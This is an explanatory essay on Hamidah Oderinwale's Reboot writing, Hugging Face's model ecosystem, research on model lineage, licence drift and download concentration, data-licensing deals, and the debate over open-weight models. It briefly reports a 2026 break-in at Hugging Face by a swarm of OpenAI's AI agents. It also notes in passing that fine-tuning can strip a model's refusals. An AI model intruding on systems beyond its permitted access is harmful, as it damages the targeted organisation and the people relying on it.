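# Hamidah Oderinwale's Reboot essays on open-weight models and open-source AI culture

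## The author, the publication and open-weight models

Hamidah Oderinwale is a researcher and writer who joined the editorial board of Reboot, a technology publication, in 2024. In her essays there and her academic papers, she repeatedly writes about how people make, share and pay for the materials that research and artificial intelligence (AI) depend on. These materials include open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The main place to find them is the website of the company Hugging Face, where users publish models and modified versions of one another's models.

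Reboot took on six editors in 2024: Oderinwale, Hannah Scott, Kevin Baker, Morry Kolman, Shira Abramovich and Shohini Gupta. Oderinwale was then a student at McGill University and a non-resident fellow at IFP, a Washington think tank, where she worked on high-skilled immigration and metascience, the study of how science gets done. She was about to spend time doing research in the San Francisco Bay Area. She had also taken part in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that examines the datasets behind leading AI models.

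In her 2024 introduction, Oderinwale said she hoped to explore tacit knowledge at Reboot, meaning the know-how that people pick up by doing something and find hard to write down. She wondered how biologists generate research questions, how engineers develop craftsmanship and how theorists define beautiful work. The habits of people who tinker with AI models are a closely related subject, but she did not mention open models.

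Oderinwale's first signed piece for Reboot was *From Papyrus to Preprints*, published in December 2024 and edited by Baker. It is about arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before peer review. Reboot's archive also lists two issues of a round-up column that she wrote with other editors in March and April 2025, and *Pricing the Machine Feed*, a May 2025 piece about what we owe the people behind AI's data.

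Oderinwale also did research while writing the essays. In August 2025, when she was still affiliated with McGill, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. She therefore knows Hugging Face as a dataset as well as a culture, which is unusual for an essayist. The August 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists both authors at Open Data Labs.

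### Reboot

Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai were undergraduates when they founded Reboot in 2020. In *By And For Technologists*, a talk at a magazine launch in San Francisco, Sun (2025) recalled that people in technology were then arguing about Facebook and the end of democracy, and about whether OpenAI deserved its name after holding back GPT-2, an early language model. Access to models was therefore already in dispute when Reboot began. The founders wanted a position between refusing technology and hyping it, and they wanted to work it out with other people early in their careers.

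Reboot publishes a newsletter of essays and interviews and a print magazine, *Kernel*, and runs book clubs and public conversations with authors. Volunteers also once ran a student fellowship, according to Reboot's *State of Play*. Reboot is a nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor (a larger charity that handles its money), with grants from funders including the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation. It is still active; Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists a sixth issue of *Kernel*, on the theme of feeds.

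Reboot described itself as "techno-optimist" for its first five years, and in 2021 Sun wrote a manifesto for a progressive version of techno-optimism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later published his own techno-optimist manifesto, which Sun reads as treating anyone who gets in the way of acceleration and profit as the enemy. Andreessen's firm had more money and more followers, and Reboot's editors grew tired of explaining that they meant something else. In July 2025 they settled on a new mission, "a publication by and for technologists". Sun thanked Oderinwale and the rest of the board for their part in the discussions.

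The meaning of that phrase depends on who counts as a technologist. Sun defines one as "anyone who exercises agency to shape technologies toward their goals", whatever their job. This includes software engineers, company founders, people who make small apps for themselves, hacktivists, and artists who work with traffic cameras, but scrolling isn't enough to qualify. By this definition, a hobbyist who downloads a language model and retrains it on her own letters is a technologist.

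As part of its new mission, Reboot prefers writers who have used a tool and know where it fails, and who don't write for a living. Sun said that hype and doom both rely on sweeping proclamations, and that most people who expect AI to cure cancer or start a world war have worked in neither medicine nor military strategy. Reboot now pays its writers $750 for a newsletter essay, more than double the old rate. Its preference for firsthand experience has much to recommend it, but a builder who knows her own five models well can't speak for the other three million, so questions about the whole population have to be answered by counting.

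### What a download contains

A trained language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. The program cuts the text into fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The last layer produces a probability for every fragment that could come next. The program picks one of these fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

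Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over enormous amounts of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragments more likely. The developers then stop training and freeze the weights. These hold whatever grammar, facts and manners the model has picked up, although a person can interpret hardly any single weight. Anyone who has the file of weights and a program to run it has a working copy of the model.

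The owner of a closed model keeps its weights file private. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, users reach the model through a chatbot or an API, which lets one program send requests to another, but they can't see the weights, source code or training data. The owner can alter the model overnight, retire it or refuse certain requests. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights file and can then control copies only through the licence and the courts.

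Trinity, a 2026 language model from Arcee AI, an American startup of about thirty people, is an example of an open-weight model. In softcoded's *Open House*, a new Arcee employee who had just left Microsoft AI compared the two companies. Microsoft had announced seven in-house models in June and offered them through closed channels, whereas Arcee had committed everything to one model and let anyone download it. The writer is hardly neutral about the merits, but Arcee's customers clearly receive the model itself rather than only access to it.

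Somebody who has downloaded Trinity can run it with the internet unplugged, so that private documents never leave the building. She can keep the same version for ten years. She can also change it, and there are four usual ways of doing so:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, for instance legal contracts or Icelandic, and shifts the weights accordingly.
- An adapter is a small extra set of weights. The builder trains only these and leaves the original numbers alone, which is much cheaper.
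- Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model takes up less memory and loses a little accuracy.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Any of these produces a new model, which she can post in turn if the licence permits. The original makers would not welcome some of the changes, such as training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Borthwick (2026), *Hugging Face + Nvidia*, describes a break-in at Hugging Face itself in the summer of 2026 by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Staff tried to trace the intruders with closed models, but refusals caused by the models' guardrails got in the way, so they turned to open tools. John Borthwick has a financial interest in the open side, since his firm Betaworks was Hugging Face's first investor, and he has favored open models for a decade. The episode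 still shows a practical reason to use them, because the company needed a model whose limits it could set itself and had no time during the break-in to ask a vendor for an exemption.

*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, is about the difference between releasing a model's parts and having the means to use them, which include computing equipment and technical skill. It compares two open-weight models with two closed ones on these grounds. The equipment needed depends on the model's size. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which must fit into fast memory for the model to run at a decent speed. That is too much for an ordinary laptop. Quantization to half a byte per weight reduces it to about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. The largest open models are many times bigger, and few people could run one at home.

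Makers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data, much of the code used to prepare the data and run the training, and records of which settings they tried, what failed and what they changed partway through. Without these, an outsider can test how the model behaves but cannot look up what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Makers withhold this material partly because of competition and partly because some of the data belongs to others. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list several data licences, including News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years. Under such licences the seller normally keeps ownership, so a lab that trained on licensed newspaper articles could not readily release them for download.

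This is why "open-weight" and "open source" are separate terms. In software, open source means that people receive the human-readable code, with permission to study, change and redistribute it. Applied strictly to AI, the term would require releasing everything others need to study and rebuild the model, which is more than the weights. According to a policy report quoted in Nottingham's *open-source / open-weight distinction*, a model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, as with Llama or Mixtral, and whether it is also open source depends on its licence.

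Ordinary usage is looser than either test. Laufer and colleagues call Hugging Face the leading provider of "open source models", and they use "open models" to mean those that come with some or all of their materials. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August moves directly from the benefits of open-source software to the case for open-weight models. The parallel holds for price and freedom to modify, but it is weaker for the "shared foundation of knowledge" that the letter credits to open source. Programmers could learn how open-source software worked by reading its code, whereas nobody learns how to train a model by looking at its weights. The people who build these models disagree about whether the looser usage is harmless.

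### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, founded by Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, started as a chatbot (Xinhua, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD*, 2026). According to Borthwick, Delangue and Chaumond came to Betaworks in New York in 2016 to build an AI companion for general conversation, when most bots did one narrow job such as reporting the weather. Users were soon exchanging more than a million messages a day with it. When Google released BERT, an influential language model, the team published a version for PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit, in less than a week. They decided that the tools were a bigger business than the chatbot.

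The site has been the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Each model has its own page, normally with a model card, in which the maker describes the model's purpose, performance and risks. Visitors can download the files, see which base model the maker started from, and like the model. In September 2026 the most-liked model was Qwen3.8-27B, which had collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month.

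Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described the site's size that same month in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He reported more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with more than 200,000 companies among the users. Huang was describing a business he was buying, but the number of models is believable, since Laufer and colleagues had found 1.86 million for their 2025 paper and the site was growing quickly. That number includes compressed copies made in an afternoon as well as models that took months to train, and each counts as one. One IBM model and its descendants accounted for 147 entries.

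Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. On 3 September 2026 Huang announced an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance. Some commentary, including Borthwick's, treated the purchase as settled. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go to a staff retention programme. Nvidia was already an investor in Hugging Face.

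Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which puts that revenue at roughly $150 million. Nvidia is presumably paying for Hugging Face's position as a distributor of open models rather than for its current income. That position worries the US Justice Department. Its officials have been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarised in late October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia already sells the chips on which most of these models run. By Huang's own count, it is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models, and the purchase would make it the site's owner as well.

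Huang has promised that none of this will affect users. He wrote that Hugging Face will go on hosting models from every maker and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the site or deploy from it. His announcement did not specify how long these promises would last or name anyone outside the company who could enforce them, so for now they depend largely on Nvidia's management keeping its word. Huang left the chief executive's post on 12 November, the board reinstated him on the 23rd, and he returned to work on 1 December. Delangue said the changes had not derailed the plan.

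## What the Reboot essays argue

A search for Oderinwale's work in Reboot found no essay devoted to open-weight models or Hugging Face. The closest match is *Datapoints are all you need*, a piece of fewer than 400 words from 28 April 2025. It is mainly about privacy and whether outsiders can check how an AI company handles people's conversations. Oderinwale doubts that open source would solve this problem.

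The piece came out in Macrodoses, a column in which Reboot's editors share mini-essays, links and pictures. Oderinwale probably wrote it, but this is an inference. Reboot's archive credits the issue, which contains five items, to five editors. The item on Berkeley's computer science PhD programme fits Jessica Dai, who was a student there. The item on cuts at the US health department fits Shohini Gupta, who works in healthcare, and the one on container ships fits Jacob Kuppermann, who likes odd fragments of technology history. That leaves data privacy and the design of AI websites for Oderinwale and Jasmine Sun. Oderinwale likes personal websites, so she could have written the design item. But the privacy item is closer to her work on datasets, and the design item fits Sun, who often writes about Silicon Valley's culture.

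People other than Oderinwale wrote some of the Reboot pieces that sound closest to this subject. Lila Shroff wrote *Datasets as Imagination* (2023), about well-made datasets as works of art, and Belinda Li wrote *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism* (2023), about what happens to innovation when science is privatized.

### Privacy tools as black boxes

Oderinwale begins with a paper on DataMap, a privacy-preserving application for visualizing data with many variables. Researchers normally need to know a dataset fairly well before they can plot it usefully. As she reads it, the paper suggests that a script can extract the main patterns without anyone looking at the data. She mentions principal components, the combinations of variables along which the records differ most. In a household survey, for example, income, floor space and number of cars might rise together, and the analysis would combine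 them into one axis.

She then turns to services that promise never to look at their users' data. This restriction protects people who tell secrets to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, or do their taxes online. But it also makes statistics drawn from the data harder to check, and anyone who uses them to make decisions has to rely on an algorithm whose workings they can't see.

Her next example is differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau adopted for the 2020 census. She notes that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have also deployed it. The method adds controlled random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Formally, an algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

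Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose a town wants to publish the number of residents with diabetes. Adding or removing one resident changes the count by at most one. If the town chooses ε = 0.1, it can add noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/0.1 = 10. The noise will shift the count up or down by 10 people on average. Including any one resident can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105.

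This makes differential privacy a poor example of a black box. Anyone with the right training can check the proof, and the town can publish its method without revealing the noise it drew. The public still has to trust that an organisation runs the algorithm it describes and has chosen a sensible ε. With ε = 10, one person's record could make a result up to 22,000 times more likely, which is a very weak guarantee. Oderinwale puts "private" in quotation marks when she describes the companies' systems, possibly because of this problem, but she doesn't explain why.

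Her argument is stronger on Clio, a system that Anthropic released in December 2024 to study how people use AI while protecting their privacy. In Reboot's April issue, she describes a model that rates the sensitivity of data points on a five-point scale. Anthropic calls its approach to privacy "empirically validated". Such tests can measure how often private details got through in the cases tried, but they put no mathematical limit on what might get through in other cases. Oderinwale says the method raises questions but doesn't list them. One is whether the model would notice details that are harmless on their own but identify someone when combined, such as a rare job and the name of a small town.

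She also objects that outsiders can't fact-check the details of such methods. She distrusts supposedly objective findings from researchers who work with the companies whose products they evaluate. Her concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, although it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. The item on Berkeley in the same issue makes the problem look harder to solve, because its author reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly eliminated real collaborations with outside academics. Researchers who don't work with the companies may be more independent, but they have less to examine.

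### The limits of open source

Oderinwale sees limits to what open source can solve. She thinks companies are unlikely to release the source code of tools like Clio soon, and suggests that outside organisations working on privacy technology, such as OpenMined, could help in the meantime. She adds that even if the code became public, "only individuals who care to look" could understand how the tools work.

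Oderinwale doesn't address the obvious objection that most people don't need to read the code themselves. If one competent programmer finds that it leaks private messages and tells everybody, millions of users benefit. Open code gives outsiders the chance to find such a flaw, but somebody still needs the time and a reason to search for it, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source encryption software that much of the web relied on. The faulty code had been public for about two years.

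Wanting to look may not be enough either. Trask (2025), who works at OpenMined, co-wrote *Beyond Release*, the paper on access to AI systems. *Beyond Release* divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility, which roughly mean whether people have the equipment, can operate the system and find it useful. If Clio's code were public, a curious student might read it and still lack the computing power or data to test it. Oderinwale's phrase makes access sound mostly like a matter of motivation, which understates the problem she describes.

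Oderinwale's example, Clio, runs on Anthropic's systems, so publishing its code would not prove that the company runs the same code on real conversations. An outside auditor would need access to the working system to check that. This strengthens her case against treating open source as a cure-all, but she doesn't mention it.

The argument is quite different for open-weight models, because someone who runs one offline doesn't have to trust a company's privacy tool. Oderinwale doesn't consider this option.

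## What research on Hugging Face shows about open models

Oderinwale's research deals with open-weight models much more directly than her Reboot piece does. She, Benjamin Laufer and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones people had made from which others. They then compared related models to see what builders tend to change.

The researchers first collected a record of every public model through Hugging Face's API, which returns lists of at most 1,000 models. They then requested the model cards one at a time. The full dataset, which anyone can download, is about 10 gigabytes, and the cards make up roughly 95% of that.

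Each record is a block of structured text, called metadata, that lists the model's name, task, creation date, likes and downloads, along with tags for details such as its licence and languages. A tag can also name the model's parent. For example, someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba can tag the result with the original's name. The researchers used these tags to link models to their parents and build family trees. A merged model has at least two parents, which breaks the tree structure, so they left merges out when they compared relatives.

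The number of links depends on what one counts. The comparison of relatives used 191,072 fine-tuning links, and the analysis of licences used 320,065 parent–child pairs. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 3.02 million links of all types in the same dataset. That is more than one link per model. Only merges, which are rare, have more than one parent, so the total may count some links twice.

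### One family

The family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members across five generations when the team took its snapshot. Builders had made 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions directly from Granite 3.1. Only two of these 18 models, both fine-tuned, had recorded children. One had many more than the other, and its branch kept dividing.

So 128 of IBM's 146 descendants came through two of the 18 children. If the builder of the more popular one had introduced a fault, it could have spread to a large part of the family even though IBM's own model didn't have it.

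Quantized copies often have no descendants because people usually fine-tune when they want something new. In many of the larger families, a popular base model has many children but few grandchildren. But some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, has the most children of any model.

### How the team measured resemblance

To compare two models, the researchers turned each one's metadata into a list of numbers, with one number for every common term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that record and lower if it appears in many other records, so sharing a rare tag counts for more than sharing "English". They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

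similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom adjusts for the size of each list. The fraction equals 0 if the records share no terms and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions.

Suppose a parent model has tags for text generation, the Gemma licence, English and French. Two builders fine-tune it separately, and both children have tags for text generation, the Apache licence and English. If every tag has equal weight, each child's similarity to the parent is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58, while the children's similarity to each other is 1.

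Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. If the changes were random, parents and children should be more alike than siblings, because each child would depart from the parent in its own way. Builders who don't know one another are apparently making the same changes. The general trends held under all three measures the team tried, for both the metadata and the model cards.

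The result mostly describes popular base models, because the team sampled pairs of siblings in proportion to how many pairs each model has. A model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs, while a model with two children has one. The result also concerns descriptions of models rather than their weights. If two people use the same fine-tuning software, it may fill in the same tags for both, even if one model drafts contracts and the other writes poems. Laufer and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the conference version that the platform's tools shape what people build.

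### What changes from parent to child

The licence changed in 14.98% of parent–child pairs, or about 48,000 times. The researchers ranked 20 common licences so that as many of these changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one, and 84% did. If the changes were random, no ranking would fit much more than half of them. Google's Gemma licence and most of Meta's Llama licences come early in the ranking, while Apache 2.0 and several other licences with few or no limits on use come later.

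This is odd because the early licences are meant to bind later builders. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, which also forbids uses such as pornography. Yet builders who replace the Gemma licence most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules. Laufer and colleagues say such changes often violate the original terms, and suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of being sued. But many builders may pick a familiar licence without reading the old one, since Apache 2.0 and MIT already make up more than 60% of the licences people report. Someone who relies on the licence listed for a modified Gemma model could therefore break Google's terms without knowing it.

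Languages need a different measure because a model can have several. For a parent with languages P and a child with languages C, the rate of change is

1 − |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|,

which is one minus the number of shared languages divided by the number of languages that either lists. If the parent lists English, French and Chinese and the child lists English, French and German, they share two out of four, and the rate is one half. Children tend to list far fewer languages than their parents, and the changes run strongly towards English. More than 75% of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese is second at 4.4%. The researchers found no similar shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese base models.

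They see this as a sign of demand for English-language products, which is plausible. But the tags probably exaggerate the loss of other languages. A multilingual model fine-tuned on English contracts may still answer in French, and the builder may not have tested for French or listed it.

Derived models also tend to have thinner documentation. Where both parent and child have a model card, the child's is about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length of the parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card may be enough for a quantized copy if the reader can look up the original. It's a bigger problem for a fine-tuned model, because the parent's card doesn't cover what the new builder added.

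### Missing relatives

The family trees contain only what builders declare. If a builder forgets or chooses not to tag the parent model, the new model appears to have no parent. Companies also release one design in several sizes as separate base models, so the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated. The trees also omit models that are never uploaded, such as a downloaded model that a bank fine-tunes on its own files, and a lot of serious work may be done this way.

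This matters for models that handle both images and text. In the same dataset, Cebrian found that about 60% of them had no recorded parent, and that only 50 of 22,928 fine-tuned children of text generators could also handle images. Cebrian concludes that this ability enters model families through a few founders and then spreads among their descendants. The spread is well supported, since 94.5% of the fine-tuned image-and-text models with a recorded parent came from another such model. The role of founders is less certain. Cebrian notes that many image-and-text models reuse a text model as a component, so some apparent founders probably have unrecorded parents.

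Researchers are trying to work out which model another was fine-tuned from when that record is missing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents one method, but it assumes that the researcher has every model in the tree, including the intermediate ones, which is not the case when some are private.

### Who holds influence

Shayne Longpre and colleagues counted downloads rather than models, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of his eight co-authors, Irene Solaiman, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, work at Hugging Face. Oderinwale distrusts this kind of arrangement in her Reboot piece. The team released its download data, so outsiders can redo the calculations, but they can't inspect the original logs.

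The team counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The million or so models it dropped accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. The 2,875 most downloaded models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for almost half.

Some downloads don't involve a person choosing a model. A popular program called vLLM, for example, automatically fetches an old Meta model whenever its developers run their tests. The team therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation for its main results. This excludes much of the automatic traffic, but also downloads by people who have good reasons to stick with an old model.

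To measure concentration, the researchers used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study monopolies. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If one developer has 60% of downloads and two others have 20% each, H is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Five developers with equal shares would give 0.2. Squaring makes the index sensitive to the largest shares, so the team also used the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all developers and runs from 0 (all equal) to 1.

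By both measures, influence spread out and then started to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists began making adapters for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from about 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

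The table gives shares of downloads among the most popular models, which Longpre and colleagues paid people to examine by hand.

| Type of model | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| From individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Quantized | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| With public training data | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| With an open-use licence | 81.4% | 55.1% |
| With no documented licence | 17.3% | 31.2% |

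How much influence hobbyists have gained depends on who gets credit for a modified model. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded developer of new models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It mainly repackages other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers. This gives the group some influence over which models people try, but the original developers decided what those models learned.

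For some results, the researchers traced each downloaded model back to the model it was originally derived from and credited the download to that model's developer. Developers outside the top 20 still accounted for more than half of downloads. But when a model has no recorded parent model, its uploader keeps the credit. These missing records make influence look more widely spread than it is, by an unknown amount.

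The comparison between countries is less certain. China had 17.1% of recent downloads and the United States had 15.8%, but unaffiliated users and international or online groups had 57.6%, which the researchers didn't assign to any country. Hugging Face warns that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings. In a later version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues refer to "usage share" instead of market power, and say that downloads don't directly measure deployment or revenue. They also note that models since deleted or made private are missing from the history.

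The fall in open-use licences over the years can be consistent with the drift towards permissive licences that Oderinwale and her co-authors found, because they compared models with the parent models they were built from. Companies can attach more conditions to new base models while the people who adapt those models drop the conditions. About half of the fall also matches a rise in models with no stated licence, which isn't the same as a rise in restrictions.

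The fall in public training data is partly due to labelling. The annotators judged a modified model only by the data its builder had added, and marked it "not disclosed" if the builder mentioned none. A quantized copy of a model with fully public data would therefore be marked "not disclosed", although quantizing a model needn't involve any new training data. Even if every quantized download in 2025 were mislabelled this way, the share with public data would be only about 52%, far below the earlier 79.3%, so the decline looks real. The researchers' claim that undisclosed data overtook public data for the first time in 2025 is much weaker, because it rests on a gap of about three percentage points.

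### Who gets paid for the data

Oderinwale's other paper is about the training data itself. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals from 2020 to 2025, taken from public announcements, company filings and news reports, and distinguish five pricing mechanisms:

- Per-unit pricing charges for each item. Microsoft paid $5,000 for each HarperCollins book, and author and publisher split the money equally.
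- Aggregate licensing charges a fixed fee for access to a whole collection for a set time. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts.
- Service-based pricing covers work on existing data, such as labelling images.
- Commissioning pays for new material. The company Mercor hires experts to write it for AI labs.
- An open commons costs the user nothing. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, is one example.

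They conclude that most deals exclude the people who made the data, with seven of the 24 paying the original creators and 17 not. Their own table is less clear-cut, with a plain "no" for nine deals and a "yes" for eight, counting Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which was really the end of a lawsuit. The other seven are unclear, partial, variable or not applicable, and one of these is Salesforce's purchase of a whole software company. Their conclusion holds for several of the biggest licences, including those for News Corp's journalism and Reddit's posts, but 24 publicly reported deals are too few to establish it for the whole market.

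The paper also describes a problem that helps explain why licensed data stays private. A buyer can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but anyone who has seen it can copy it. Secrecy protects the seller, but when a lab releases only a model's weights, a journalist can't check whether the model was trained on her articles. Models fine-tuned from it may also benefit from her work, and their builders probably know no more about the original data than she does.

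Publishing the data would let her find out but wouldn't get her paid. LAION, a public collection of captioned images, is also in the deals table, with no cash value.

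## Readers' responses and the dispute over open models

Oderinwale's Reboot essays drew little public response. In August 2025, Reboot's archive page showed 10 likes for *From Papyrus to Preprints* and 17 for *Pricing the Machine Feed*, compared with a median of 20 for the 24 posts on the page. Thirteen of the posts also had a second number, apparently a comment count, but neither of hers did. The April 2025 issue of Macrodoses, which contains the item on data privacy, had 39 likes and a second count of 8, the highest on the page, but readers may have been reacting to one of its other four items.

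A limited search found no replies by other writers, citations of the essays or forum threads about them. Two readers commented on Reboot's 2024 announcement of its new editors, but Oderinwale hadn't yet published an essay there. The only outside help she credits for the arXiv essay came before publication, when Ben Recht gave input and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, answered an email. There is more evidence of others using her research, since Cebrian's study of image-and-text models uses the dataset she helped build.

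The wider debate about open models has continued without reference to Oderinwale's essays. People disagree about whether open weights spread power and whether the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks.

### Do open weights spread power?

Twenty-five companies and organisations endorsed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft posted a copy in August. The signatories include Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as the model developers Arcee (Trinity), IBM (Granite) and Black Forest Labs (FLUX).

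Their first argument is about access. A hospital or small manufacturer that can't train an advanced model from scratch can download one for routine work and pay for the most capable models only when a problem needs them. The savings can be large. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a live news page, lists a price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for the open-weight GLM-5.2, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is more capable, but many tasks don't require it.

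The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition and give customers more control. When anyone can run the same weights, several companies can sell access to one model and compete on price. A customer can also switch suppliers and keep the model it has adapted.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, had rejected this kind of argument five months earlier, in an interview that the AI Now Institute (2026) published before an AI summit in India. She says that "open source" referred to precise licences in software, and she thinks these arguably did decentralise power. She calls the term's use for AI "narrative arbitrage", because people assume that AI has the virtues of open software when the two work differently.

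Whittaker sees the concentration of data and computing systems as what is new about current AI. The dominant companies also have established distribution networks and can define the tools and standards that others use, and publishing a model's weights changes none of this. She thinks governments outside the United States and China are right to worry about depending on those two countries, but that "openness" reassures them without making them independent.

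Whittaker still sees uses for open models. She told the AI Now Institute that a factory may need one that runs on its own premises to keep its data confidential. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photographs, so that people can blur a crowd before posting a picture. The model runs on the phone, so the photograph isn't sent elsewhere for processing. She says large language models are too big to run on a phone. That is still true of the strongest models, but the smallest language models can now do so.

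The two sides mostly mean different things by power. The signatories are thinking of a customer's power over its supplier, and Whittaker of the power to build the next model. If the hospital runs an open model on rented computers and the rental company doubles its price, the hospital can take the same weights to a competitor, which it couldn't do with a closed model. Whittaker underrates this advantage. But the hospital can't make the model's successor, and if the developer stops publishing weights, the hospital will be left with an ageing model. It probably also rents its computers from one of a few cloud companies.

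The signatories concede part of her point when they ask policymakers for wider access to computing for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. Nobody would need these if downloading weights were enough to compete. Hugging Face's download figures don't settle the question either, because the hobbyists who gained ground after 2022 were often adapting or repackaging models that larger developers had trained.

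### Who pays for open models

Four days after the letter, Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor, discloses that he also works at Google DeepMind. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because cheap ones threaten their valuations, and that academics cheer for openness because their research depends on it, as his own does. He is also suspicious of Hugging Face, which he says asked OpenAI for $100 million after the break-in, apparently as a gift to its own platform.

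The letter's signatories claim that open weights create rivalry among chip suppliers as well as model developers. Artzi's comment on Nvidia suggests nearly the reverse, that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi's argument is more convincing on this point because the signatories don't explain how downloading a model would help a rival chipmaker.

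A selfish motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Artzi takes the arguments seriously. He accepts that some security concerns are valid. In favor of open models, he thinks a variety of models could keep everyone from drifting into a single way of thinking, and that models on people's own devices could slow the loss of privacy. He complains that both camps neglect the questions of money and China.

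Open models are harder to fund than open-source software. Programmers who contribute to open-source software mostly give their own time, but training a large model also takes expensive hardware and a great deal of electricity. Closed-model companies may indirectly cover some of that cost through distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. If the makers of open models rely on it heavily, they are benefiting from research that their competitors paid for. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation, because the timing doesn't fit or the technique may not be effective enough.

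The signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want the law to target only unlawful extraction from closed models. That distinction is sensible, but if customers move to cheap models distilled from expensive ones, the developers of the expensive ones will still have less money to train the next generation.

Nvidia is one possible source of funds. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* puts its reported spending on open models at $26 billion. If thousands of companies build and run their own models, they will need chips, and Nvidia could earn more from selling those than it spends on giving models away. For its own Nemotron models, it releases the training code and all the data it legally can, as well as the weights.

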